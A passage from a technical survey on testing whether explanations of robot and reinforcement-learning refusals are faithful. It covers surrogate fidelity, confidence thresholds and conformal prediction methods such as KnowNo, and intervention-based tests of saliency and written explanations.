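Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, explain an agent's actions in words. Their software sorts each feature into levels such as "low" and "high", groups the states in which the agent took a given action and lists the conditions those states share. For an agent that controls a phone mast's antenna, a user can ask when it will tilt the antenna up and get an answer such as "when interference is below medium and throughput is low". The researchers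 then turn these explanations back into rules and test whether the rules select the same actions as the agent.

### How high agreement can hide refusals

Agreement between a surrogate and a policy depends mostly on the actions the policy takes most often. In the ReShap experiments, one Ms. Pac-Man policy took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Every surrogate matched it perfectly, and Qian and colleagues rightly disregard the result.

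Refusals are usually rare, so a surrogate can match a robot's decisions in most states without explaining any of its refusals. If a robot refuses in 200 of 10,000 states, or 2%, a surrogate that never predicts a refusal matches it 98% of the time.

Terra and colleagues also report recall. For each action, they take the states where the policy chooses it and measure how often the rules choose it too, then average over the actions. In Mountain Car, a simulation with three actions, rules with two levels per feature matched the policy in 87.9% of states, but their recall was only 62.7%. Rules that matched the policy in 94% of the states for two actions and never chose the third would have the same recall. With five levels per feature, agreement and recall were both 91.6%, so recall rose much more than agreement.

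The remedy is to measure fidelity on the refusals separately, and then on the states nearest to them in which the policy acts. Suppose all 200 refusals happened in a dark kitchen because the detector score was too low, and that in the 200 nearest states the kitchen was equally dark but the score was high enough:

| Surrogate's rule | All 10,000 states | 200 refusals | 200 nearest states |
|---|---|---|---|
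| Never refuse | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse in the dark | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuse if the detector score is too low | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rules have the same overall agreement but fail in opposite ways. If the test left out the nearest states, "refuse in the dark" would look like a perfect explanation of the refusals. The tester has to decide what counts as near. Comparing pixels is risky because a change in sunlight can alter more of the image than a hand entering the sink. It is sensible to start with states from just before the robot stopped.

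Some surrogates lose refusals because of how they are built. The rules of Terra and colleagues keep the most common conditions for each action and, in their preferred setting, drop roughly the rarest 30% of cases in each group. If a robot usually refuses because a request is ambiguous and occasionally because a child is near the stove, the explanation could omit the child. When one condition leads to several actions, the rules also favour the most frequent action. If a robot acts in 60% of states with a low detector score and refuses in the other 40%, a rule based only on that score would predict that it always acts in those states.

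A surrogate that matches every refusal may still use different features from the policy. If the detector's score is too low whenever it is dark and never otherwise, "refuse in the dark" and "refuse if the score is too low" predict the same refusals on every recorded state. To tell which rule the policy follows, we have to change the lighting while holding the score fixed, or the reverse, and run the policy itself.

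### Explaining an absence

"I see no sponge" is harder to interpret than "I see a hand", because very different situations can produce it:

| Situation | What the robot's record should show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The counter is empty | The whole counter was in view and nothing on it resembled a sponge | Fetching a sponge |
| The sponge is behind the kettle | Part of the counter was out of view | Moving the kettle |
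| The sponge is mostly under water | One area scored 0.31, below a cut-off of 0.50 | Draining the sink |

The logic that Mota and Sridharan use can separate some of these cases because it distinguishes believing that a statement is false from not believing that it is true. A statement can therefore be true, false or unknown. If the robot sees that the whole counter is empty, it can believe that there is no sponge there, but if the kettle blocks its view, the sponge's presence is unknown. A robot whose software treats everything unknown as false would report "There is no sponge" in both cases, and its owner might buy another sponge unnecessarily.

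An absence is also hard to trace. In this kind of logic, "not believed true" holds when no rule or observation establishes the statement, so the proof tree has no observation of the absence at its end. The robot needs a separate record of where it looked to tell its owner whether it searched the whole counter or only the part in front of the kettle.

Saliency maps are little help here, because a missing sponge has no pixels to highlight. A map might mark the spot by the tap where the sponge usually sits, but a viewer could think something there stopped the robot. A concept such as "sponge visible: no" applies to all three situations in the table, so a bottleneck policy would need further concepts, such as "counter fully visible", to distinguish them.

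Adding a sponge to the image gives a clearer answer. If the robot then sets off, it had probably refused because it didn't detect a sponge. But a sponge in plain view would end the refusal in all three situations. To find out which situation the robot was in, the tester also has to move the kettle and drain the sink, one at a time. If only moving the kettle makes the robot set off, the faithful explanation is "I can't see behind the kettle." If only draining the sink does, it is "Something in the sink scored 0.31 as a sponge, and I need 0.50."

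## Is a confidence threshold an explanation?

The sponge robot from the opening example stayed still because its best reading of the request scored 0.45, below the cut-off of 0.80. "I was not sure enough" is therefore a faithful explanation of the refusal, but it is nearly useless to the owner, who still doesn't know whether to speak more precisely, turn on a light or clean the camera.

The robot should at least give both the score and the cut-off, because an owner who hears only "I scored 0.45" might think that 0.55 would have been enough.

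### What the score measures

It is tempting to read 0.45 as a 45% chance of being right. That reading works only if the robot is calibrated, which Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define as

$$\mathbb{P}(Y=1\mid C=c)=c\quad\text{for every }c$$

When a calibrated robot reports 80% confidence, it completes the task 80% of the time. Miscalibration is usually measured by grouping trials by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate. If a robot reports about 45% confidence in 100 trials and succeeds in 70 of them, the gap for that group is about 25 percentage points.

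Many VLAs choose each movement as a series of tokens, for example one for each direction in which the gripper can move or turn. They don't produce a score for the whole task, so Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If these are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.6. The network learned those probabilities by predicting the next movement, so only measurement can show whether their average also predicts success. *VLAConf* (2026) calculates confidence from the network's internal features instead, which also works for VLAs that don't use tokens.

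A calibrated score may not explain a robot's refusal. The policies that Zollo and Zemel describe carry out the most probable movement whatever the average is, so their confidence can't cause a refusal until someone adds a cut-off. If a robot does compare its score with a cut-off, the score can cause a refusal even when it is badly calibrated. The robot that would have succeeded 70% of the time declined because its score of 0.45 was below the cut-off of 0.80.

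Correcting the calibration can make an explanation less faithful. A common correction, Platt scaling, adjusts the score using a curve fitted to past successes and failures, without changing the robot's movements. Suppose an engineer applies it only to the number on the robot's display, so that 0.45 becomes 0.70. The displayed number is now a better forecast, but the robot refused because of the 0.45. Zollo and Zemel fit a separate curve for each dimension of movement and then average the results, which can change which of two scores is higher. A robot that used the raw score but displayed the corrected one could then refuse one task and accept another for which it displayed lower confidence.

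### How KnowNo decides to ask

An engineer can choose a cut-off by feel. Conformal prediction derives it from past cases, so that the right option survives at a rate chosen in advance. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that applies this to a robot whose next step comes from a language model:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
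2. The language model picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches the cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

To set the cut-off, people first label the correct option in *N* example scenarios. The calibration score for each scenario is

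$$\kappa=1-f(\text{correct option})$$

where *f* is the score that the language model gave that option. A high κ means that the model gave the right answer little weight. If the engineer accepts an error rate of ε, the software sorts the calibration scores and takes the *k*-th smallest as the quantile $\hat q$:

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,\qquad \text{keep option }y\text{ if } f(y)\geq 1-\hat q$$

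With 19 calibration cases and an error rate of 20%, *k* is 20 × 0.8, or 16. If the 16th smallest score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. For the sponge request, it keeps the readings at 0.45 and 0.35 and drops the one at 0.20, so it asks whether its owner means the dish sponge or the bath sponge.

A counting argument explains the choice of the 16th score. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 19, its calibration score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 16 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 16th smallest of the other scores, in which case the robot keeps the right option.

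This rule behaves quite differently from a fixed cut-off of 0.80 on the best reading:

| Dish sponge | Bath sponge | Sponge cake | Best reading must reach 0.80 | Exactly one reading must reach 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Declines | Asks |
| 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 | Declines | Acts |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.00 | Declines | Asks |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Acts | Acts |

"I was not sure enough" is a poor explanation of the conformal rule, since the robot acts on a best score of 0.45 in the second row but asks when the best score is 0.65 in the third. In the first row, it asks because the bath sponge scores 0.35. Moving 0.06 from the bath sponge to the cake gives the second row, where the robot acts. A faithful explanation would be "Two readings scored at least 0.30, and I act only when exactly one does." If the robot also names the two readings, its owner can say which one they meant.

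The robot also asks for help when no option reaches the cut-off, for example when all five score 0.20. In that case, the explanation "I couldn't choose between two readings" would be false.

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct option is in the set})\geq 1-\varepsilon$$

In the sponge example, the robot ends up with the right plan in at least 80% of new scenarios, including those in which a person helps. The 80% is an average over scenarios, so it isn't the chance that the robot has understood this particular request. It also doesn't show that any particular question was necessary, because a robot that asked about everything would easily meet the guarantee.

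The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a set of 19 cases can be unrepresentative. By the formula Ren and colleagues use, 1% of such sets would leave the true rate below about 56%. With 400 cases, that 1% cutoff rises to about 75%. They used 400 cases and adjusted the error rate in the calculation to make up the difference.

The guarantee for KnowNo rests on several assumptions:

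- The calibration scenarios and the new ones come independently from the same distribution.
- The text that the language model reads describes the relevant objects.
- The robot can carry out the chosen step.
- The person answers correctly.

KnowNo's guarantee does not assume that the language model's scores are accurate. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B. KnowNo still met its target of 85% correct plans with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L. If the dish sponge is option A, the robot may ask for help mainly because of the letter. The explanation "Your request was ambiguous" would then be misleading, even if the request was ambiguous. A tester could check for this by shuffling the letters and running the same request again.

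A changed environment breaks the first assumption. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) states this assumption in the weaker form that the theory needs, exchangeability, which means that the new case could swap places with any calibration case without changing the probabilities. Suppose engineers calibrate the robot in tidy kitchens and sell it to someone whose kitchen is so cluttered that the correct reading scores below 0.30 half the time. The robot still uses 0.30, so it keeps the correct reading only 50% of the time instead of 80%. If it discards the correct reading and a single wrong one remains, it acts on the wrong one without asking.

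In that kitchen, "Two readings scored at least 0.30" would still faithfully explain why the robot asked, because the robot still makes that comparison. But the claim that it asks often enough to be right 80% of the time would be false. The owner can't check that claim from the log of a single refusal, because the log would look the same in either kitchen.

Each step a robot takes also affects what it sees next, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences of steps. They score each sequence by the lowest score that any of its correct steps received, which makes the guarantee apply to the whole sequence.

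### Results since 2023

KnowNo's own results are now mainly of historical interest. These come from its tests on real robots with PaLM-2L:

| Robot | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Correct plan without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 41% |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 62% |

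In the kitchen, the plans met the target but task completion fell well short, presumably because the arm sometimes failed at a step that the theory assumes it can perform. The sorting robot came close to its target on both measures, but it asked for help at least once in almost every trial.

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on harder requests. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, with one detail changed between the two tasks in each pair. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into "a mug" or "a ceramic mug", in a kitchen with both ceramic and glass mugs. The methods typically triggered a question for every request or for none, and kept about as many options for the clear request as for the ambiguous one. In most cases, they were less accurate than having the language model label its own answer "certain" or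 "uncertain". The language models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so newer models might do better.

These pairs are also a good test of faithfulness, because almost nothing changes except the ambiguity. If a robot asks about the mug in both versions, then even if the question sounds sensible, the ambiguity probably didn't cause it.

Ivanova and colleagues attribute the lack of questions to overconfidence, since the GPT models in particular gave their first choice a much higher score than the rest. A confidence threshold can't detect uncertainty that doesn't lower the score. Newer models can be overconfident too. Yeke and colleagues examined cases in which GPT-5.4 should have abstained and found 702 in which it treated an uncertain object as visually confirmed.

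Another successor, *CoFineLLM* (2025), fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets of options and reports fewer requests for help than its baselines. *CPNav* (2026) extends the method to a new kind of robot, applying conformal sets to the actions of one that searches for an object in an unfamiliar building.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to a robot arm's movements. At each decision point, its system, R2-VLA, gives the vision-language-action model (VLA) a few relevant demonstrations from memory. A small added network then predicts how far the VLA's next movement will be from an expert's. If the predicted distance is above a cut-off, the robot asks an expert for the movement; otherwise it makes the VLA's movement.

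Their calibration method runs the robot on practice tasks with each candidate cut-off and counts the failures. Suppose the engineer allows a 20% failure rate, tests ten cut-offs on 100 tasks each, and accepts at most a 10% risk of approving any cut-off that exceeds that rate. Each cut-off then gets a tenth of that risk, or 1%. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% has a 0.6% chance of failing at most ten times and a 1.3% chance of failing at most 11 times, so a cut-off passes only if the robot fails at most ten times. The software then picks the passing cut-off with the fewest requests for help.

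In simulation, R2-VLA met its success target in 11 of 12 settings and missed the other by 1.1 percentage points. However, some targets were low, and the robot received a lot of help. For long tasks with the model π0-FAST, the target was 40%, and the robot reached 42.7% with the expert (another trained policy) supplying the movement at 66.3% of decision points. Averaged over all four groups of tasks, π0-FAST succeeded 72.0% of the time with R2-VLA and 65.5% when it asked for help equally often but at random. The score therefore helps identify when the robot needs help.

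R2-VLA adds the expert's corrections to its memory, which changes the policy's later movements. The old threshold's guarantee then no longer holds, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate with new tasks after every update. Because the threshold changes, a log that records only "above the threshold" would soon be hard to interpret.

### Finding the source of the doubt

Zollo and Zemel list several things that can lower a VLA's confidence, including an ambiguous instruction, an unfamiliar situation, and uncertainty in perception or control. The owner needs to know which of these lowered the confidence.

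One approach is to attribute the low score to features of the input. Suppose the language model reads a list of household objects, and we delete some of them from the list. If the remaining readings keep their proportions, the dish sponge's score changes like this:

| Deleted from the list | Score for the dish sponge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| Sponge cake | 0.56 |
| Bath sponge | 0.69 |
| Both | 1.00 |

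Shapley values divide the total rise of 0.55 into 0.34 for the bath sponge and 0.21 for the cake. The bath sponge has the larger share, but deleting it alone leaves the robot at 0.69, still below 0.80. An explanation of the refusal has to mention both objects, so it should attribute the failure to reach the cut-off as well as the score. (With the conformal rule, deleting the bath sponge raises the cake to 0.31, and the robot asks its owner whether she wants the dish sponge or the cake.)

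We can also separate the possible sources by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the best score now passes 0.80:

| Change | Source of doubt it tests |
|---|---|
| Ask for "the dish sponge" in the same kitchen | Ambiguity in the request |
| Repeat the request with better light and a clean lens | Poor perception |
| Repeat the request with the same objects in a familiar kitchen | Unfamiliar scene |

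If only the first change gets the sponge robot moving, "I didn't know which sponge you meant" is a faithful explanation. A familiar kitchen may also be better lit, so the tester has to keep the lighting the same in the third test.

Unfamiliarity is easy to confuse with uncertainty. R2-VLA's predictor was trained to predict the error in the movement, including on examples with deliberately unhelpful demonstrations, so the predicted error should stay low if the VLA can still find the right movement. "I have never seen a kitchen like this" may therefore be true when R2-VLA asks for help, but it wouldn't explain the request by itself. That explanation would fit a version that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison, which asked for help when the camera image was too far from the stored ones. That version asked more often and succeeded less.

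Some planners separate the sources of uncertainty from the start. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity in a person's command from perceptual uncertainty caused by a partial view. To handle perceptual uncertainty, the robot gives each doubtful obstacle a probability of being passable and plans for the different possibilities. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also separates perception from decision-making, and notes that uncertainty about the decision can persist even when perception is perfect.

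Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate an unclear request from a task that the robot can't do. Their robot samples ten possible courses of action, uses a learned model to imagine the result of each, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then scores the different results, along with "none of the above", and conformal prediction decides which to keep:

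- If one result remains, the robot carries out that action.
- If several options remain, it asks what the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements.

Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten samples are for the right-hand hole. If asked directly, the model would strongly favour that hole. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning. If it gives "right-handed" 0.6 and "left-handed" 0.4, the right-hand hole scores about 0.6 and "none of the above" about 0.4. Both are above a cut-off of 0.30, so the robot asks the person. If the answer is "left", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot asks for help with the movement. The two requests reflect the robot's different reasons for stopping.

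In simulation and on a real robot arm, with 40 requests per task, the sets contained the right options at least 85% of the time, as intended. When the model reasoned step by step instead, it tended to treat requests as ambiguous and asked about nearly all of them. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the paper's introduction reports a 30% improvement over uncalibrated methods on ambiguous requests, while its results section reports 15%.

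The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would really do. If the learned model wrongly predicts that every attempt will drop the block, the explanation "None of my attempts would work" correctly gives the robot's reason for stopping but is false about the world.

### Reporting a broken assumption

A designer can also decide in advance what the robot should be able to report. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, start from the fact that every decision algorithm relies on assumptions, for example that the gripper can grasp the objects. Their method has four steps:

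1. The designers list the assumptions and write a small program, called a checker, for each one. The checker uses sensor data to judge how well the assumption holds.
2. The robot attempts the task many times and records the checkers' results and whether it succeeded.
3. A model learns to predict the chance of success from those results.
4. Templates report which assumptions are violated, the chance of success, and what the chance would be if a given assumption held.

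They demonstrated this with a simulated robot that arranges nine blocks on a table. At one point, its chance of success was about 0.05, and the explanation added that it would have been 0.75 if the "setup grippable" assumption had held. A few steps later, according to the paper, the assumption did hold and the chance had risen to about 0.75. (The explanation printed for that later moment still lists the assumption as violated.)

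The sponge robot might assume, for example, that the word "sponge" fits only one object in the house. It could then report, "I assumed that 'sponge' meant one thing here, but three things match." This report is much more useful to the owner than the number 0.45.

Whether an explanation that cites a broken assumption is faithful depends on how the robot uses its assumptions. Cao and colleagues use the predicted chance of success to assess the robot, and their demonstration doesn't involve refusals. If another robot declined whenever this prediction fell below 0.50, it could faithfully say, "My chance was 0.05, and it would have been 0.75 with a grippable block," because the second number comes from rerunning the model that made the decision. If the sponge robot ran the assumption checkers alongside its 0.80 cut-off but didn't use them to decide, the broken assumption might still be the reason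 for the low score, but we would have to remove the other sponges to find out.

The evidence for the method is thin. Cao and colleagues trained the model on 47 trials and tested it on another 19. The model distinguished successes from failures well, but the researchers judged the explanations themselves and had also designed the assumptions. A stranger would not know what "hasPossession" means. Cao and colleagues suggest using Shapley values to divide the predicted chance among the assumptions but did not try it, and they warn that the efficient way to calculate these values requires the checkers to be independent.

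The robot also can't report an assumption that nobody listed. If the designers never considered that the sponge might be frozen to the counter, every checker could pass and the predicted chance of success would be high.

### The sponge refusal explained in three ways

The table compares explanations by value, feature and threshold for the original sponge robot. A robot with a different check would need different answers in the second column.

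| Explanation | On the decision path? | What it omits | What the listener can do with it | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value:** "Picking up the sponge has a value of only 0.12." | No | The value of waiting, and the reason for the low value | Guess at a remedy, such as moving the sponge | The robot still declines when a tester raises the value to 0.95, as it does here |
| **Feature:** "I can't see a sponge. My detector scored 0.31." | No | The score that would count as seeing one, and where the robot looked | Drain the sink or turn on a light, neither of which helps here | The robot still declines when a tester raises the detector score to 0.95, as it does here |
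| **Threshold:** "My best reading of your request scored 0.45, and I need 0.80." | Yes | The competing readings, and the reason for the doubt | Rephrase the request, without knowing which word to change | The robot still declines when a tester raises the best score to 0.85, but here it sets off |

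## How can an explanation be tested against the policy?

The sponge robot is easy to test because it compares one logged score with one cut-off. A tester can overwrite the score and see whether the robot sets off. Most VLAs have no such score, so researchers have had to find other ways to check an explanation against the policy.

### Why approval is not a test

Many researchers have evaluated explanations by asking people about them. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes one study that surveyed 31 students to find out whether videos of heat maps helped them understand game-playing agents. Such studies may measure only how convincing the maps look (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*).

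A test of an explanation needs a possible result that would count against it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that this result should come from something the explanation cannot influence. If a robot explains a refusal by saying "There is no sponge on the counter", someone can put a sponge there and see whether it still refuses. If it does, the explanation fails the test, which people couldn't discover by only reading and rating the sentence.

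### Removing what the explanation calls important

The most common test is to remove the features identified as important in the explanation and measure how much the agent's performance drops. Cheng and colleagues also describe removing everything else and checking that performance barely changes. For a refusal, the tester checks whether the robot starts moving once the stated reason is removed. If the robot says that it stopped because of a hand in the sink, the tester can paint over the hand in the camera image and run the policy again.

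Huber and colleagues ran a gradual version of this test on agents that play Atari video games. They covered the whole screen, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen), starting with those the heat map ranked highest. If the map is right, the value the agent assigns to its original action should recover quickly. They scored each map by the area under this recovery curve and used random maps as a baseline.

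The result depended heavily on what covered the pixels. In Pac-Man, a method that makes its maps by blacking out patches of the screen scored 3.08 when the test also used black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the test used random noise, it scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. Making the maps with grey patches raised the score under noise to 2.98, but those maps did about as well as random ones under black. So passing the test shows only that the agent is sensitive to those pixels when they are covered in that way.

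The main objection is that the altered image is unlike the images the policy was trained on. If a black square covers the sink, the robot may react to the square itself rather than act as it would if the sink were empty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an explanation's importance scores predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and that the interventions be of a kind that training prepared the model for. A robot's developers could meet the second condition by covering random patches of the training images.

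Different explanations can also pass the same removal test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the location ranked most important changed the network's decision in about half of the steps. Three ways of calculating importance did almost equally well on this test, although they highlighted different kinds of information.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, covered parts of the camera image for several VLAs. Replacing the target object with background lowered the average success rate of π0.5 by 76 percentage points and that of OpenVLA by 48. Covering the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's by 69 points, and covering the background lowered every model's. A drop in success is therefore easy to produce, and it can't be used to test refusals, because a robot that stays still already has a success rate of zero. If the robot still refuses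 after the tester paints over the hand in the image, the strange image may now be causing the refusal. If it fetches the sponge, that is much stronger evidence that the hand caused the original refusal, because a confusing image is unlikely to make a robot complete a task by accident.

### Editing the scene

A tester can avoid strange-looking images by changing the scene itself and letting the camera or simulator produce a new image. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this approach to check the kinds of claims researchers made from heat maps of Atari agents. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

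They then tested three hypotheses of their own by editing the games:

- **Breakout:** The player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents seem to aim for gaps that let the ball through to the top, and the heat map was bright around such a gap. When the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the gap became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.
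- **Amidar, displayed score:** The score on the screen was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned different rewards, often because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright as before.
- **Amidar, enemies:** Enemies seemed to be brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements showed no consistent relation, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

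Atrey and colleagues concluded that heat maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't establish an explanation by themselves. That seems right, though the Breakout experiment measured how the map changed rather than where the agent aimed. Agents might still aim for gaps, even though the experiment shows that the map is poor evidence of it. In the score experiment, the map correctly showed that the score mattered but couldn't show how.

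Their work led to more systematic tests. Huber and colleagues noted that the earlier method relied on people to form and check each hypothesis, and they automated the comparison of heat maps. More recently, Shi and colleagues edited the instructions given to VLAs. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" lowered success from 75% to 30%. Other replacements had little effect, and the robots often continued with the task they had learned for that scene.

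Passing an edited-scene test is good evidence that the feature affects the robot's decision in the physical scene as well as in the camera image. The test's main weakness is that an edit can change more than the tester intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, if the tester removes the hand from the sink by asking the person to leave the kitchen, the person's shadow goes too, and the robot may set off because the shadow has gone.

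### Causes and conspicuous objects in driving

In driving, many objects are easy to see but don't affect what the car does. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell these objects from the ones that matter. Suppose a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The benchmark calls the green light *active* because it is why the car proceeds. The pedestrian is *dormant* because they would affect the car if they stepped into the road. The parked car is a *distractor* because it has no effect on what the moving car does.

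An object *X* is active if removing it would have changed the car's state:

$$S(G)\neq S(G^{-X})$$

Here *G* is the scene, $G^{-X}$ is the same scene with *X* absent for the previous two seconds, and *S* is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. An object is dormant if it isn't active but one physically possible change within half a second would make it active. Any object that is neither active nor dormant is a distractor.

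Chembu and colleagues could not rerun real traffic without the green light, so the labels rest on judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed causes from recordings made in Boston and Singapore. People then reviewed every scene and corrected 46% of them, most often by reclassifying a supposed cause as a distractor. This produced 7,285 questions. An independent reviewer later audited 365 of the questions and disagreed with three answers.

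The researchers tested ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model, did best, with 70.6% of its answers right, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four driving models did worse than guessing. Training a model to drive seems to have made it worse at these questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.0%, while two driving models built on it, OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA, scored 63.8% and 54.9%.

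| Average accuracy | Questions about active objects | Questions about distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten driving VLAs | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Three general models | 63.4% | 69.9% |

Chembu and colleagues infer that driving VLAs tend to treat conspicuous objects as causes. On one set of yes-or-no questions about distractors, UniDrive-VLA scored 15.4%, far below chance, and Orion scored 94.1%. But some of this difference may come from a habit of favoring "yes" or "no". Orion also scored lowest of all 13 models on reasoning quality, so it probably had not worked out which objects mattered.

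In the benchmark, models must also plan a path for a changed scene, such as one where the light is red. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its path appropriately in 48.7%. But the researchers described the change in words and left the camera images unchanged, so a model that relied on its cameras would still be planning from images of a green light.

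Across the 13 models, a model's accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the error in the paths it planned for the original scenes. Chembu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' language and driving are separate. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

The labels in this benchmark describe what affected the car in the recording, so a high score would not show that a model's explanations of its own driving are faithful. A model could correctly answer that a parked car was irrelevant and still swerve because of it when planning its own path. To test for this, we would have to remove the parked car from the images and run the model's planner again.

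### Randomising the network

A heat map may look sensible because it traces the outlines of objects, which it could do even for an untrained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. For the model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, a gradient-based explanation is the pair of weights $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the training data.

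Huber and colleagues applied the first test to Atari agents. When they randomised the output layer, which most directly affects the agent's choice of action, one method's maps changed little. This method measured changes in the values of all actions together. When they modified it to measure only the chosen action, its maps depended much more on the output layer. The same problem could affect explanations of a robot's refusal, because a map that pools all actions may highlight whatever affects the gripper's movements in general instead of what kept the robot still.

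Failing the randomisation test is more informative than passing it. An explanation that stays the same when the network's weights change can't be describing what the network learned. But a saliency map that changes with the weights could still highlight the wrong pixels every time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for a separate measure of faithfulness alongside the randomisation check. Whether a method fails also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passes on a different set of images.

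*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says that the shuffled-label test could work for any kind of explanation if there is a suitable way to compare two of them. Randomising weights should also work for written reasons when a separate model writes them. For example, we could randomise the sponge robot's policy and leave the explaining model unchanged. If the explaining model still writes "There is no sponge on the counter", the sentence doesn't depend on the policy. If the same network produces both the sentence and the movement, random weights will turn the sentence into gibberish, so the robot will pass the test even if its explanations are unfaithful.

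The tests themselves can be checked in a similar way. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) starts with an explanation known to be perfect and makes it more and more random, which should lower its faithfulness score. Of the three measures, only the paper's own, SURF, produced scores that fell as they should.

### Planting a known cause

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows what the network actually relies on, so another approach is to train a network for which we know this in advance. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does this with pictures that each contain a digit and another shape. One network learned to identify the digit, and another learned to identify the shape. For each network, the explanation methods highlighted the object it had learned to identify.

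We could do the same with refusals by training a robot to refuse whenever there is a red sticker on the worktop. The sponge should be missing equally often with and without the sticker, so the robot can't use a missing sponge as a clue. Before testing any explanations, we would have to check that the robot had learned the rule. Suppose it refuses in 97 of 100 new scenes with the sticker and in 2 of the same 100 scenes without it. The sticker is then almost certainly the cause, and a faithful explanation has to mention it. An explanation method has failed if it gives "I can't see a sponge" as the reason in most of those 97 scenes.

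Passing the test shows that the method can find a cause of this kind, but a bright sticker is unusually easy to find. A robot's real refusals may depend on a combination of shadows, clutter and wording, which the same method may miss. The test also uses a specially trained robot, so it can't confirm any particular explanation from the original robot.

### Predicting the next refusal

If an explanation describes the policy well, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the robot will do next. In a prediction test, one group of observers sees explanations of past refusals and another group doesn't. Both then predict whether the robot will refuse in new scenes. Suppose the robot refuses in half of them. If the group that saw explanations is right 85% of the time and the other group 60%, the explanations have improved accuracy by 25 percentage points.

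The observers must not see the explanation for the scene they are predicting, since "I can't fetch the sponge because it is hidden" tells them that the robot refused. The new scenes also have to separate causes that usually occur together, such as darkness and a low detector score. The tester should include a bright kitchen with a hidden sponge and a dark kitchen where the detector still works.

Passing the test shows that the explanation contains useful information about the policy. A failure is harder to interpret, because observers may misunderstand or ignore a faithful explanation. Observers may also succeed by using common sense, so the test needs a group without explanations for comparison. Replacing the observers with a program that applies the explanation literally avoids both problems. The test then measures agreement as it does for a surrogate.

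### Changing the network's activations

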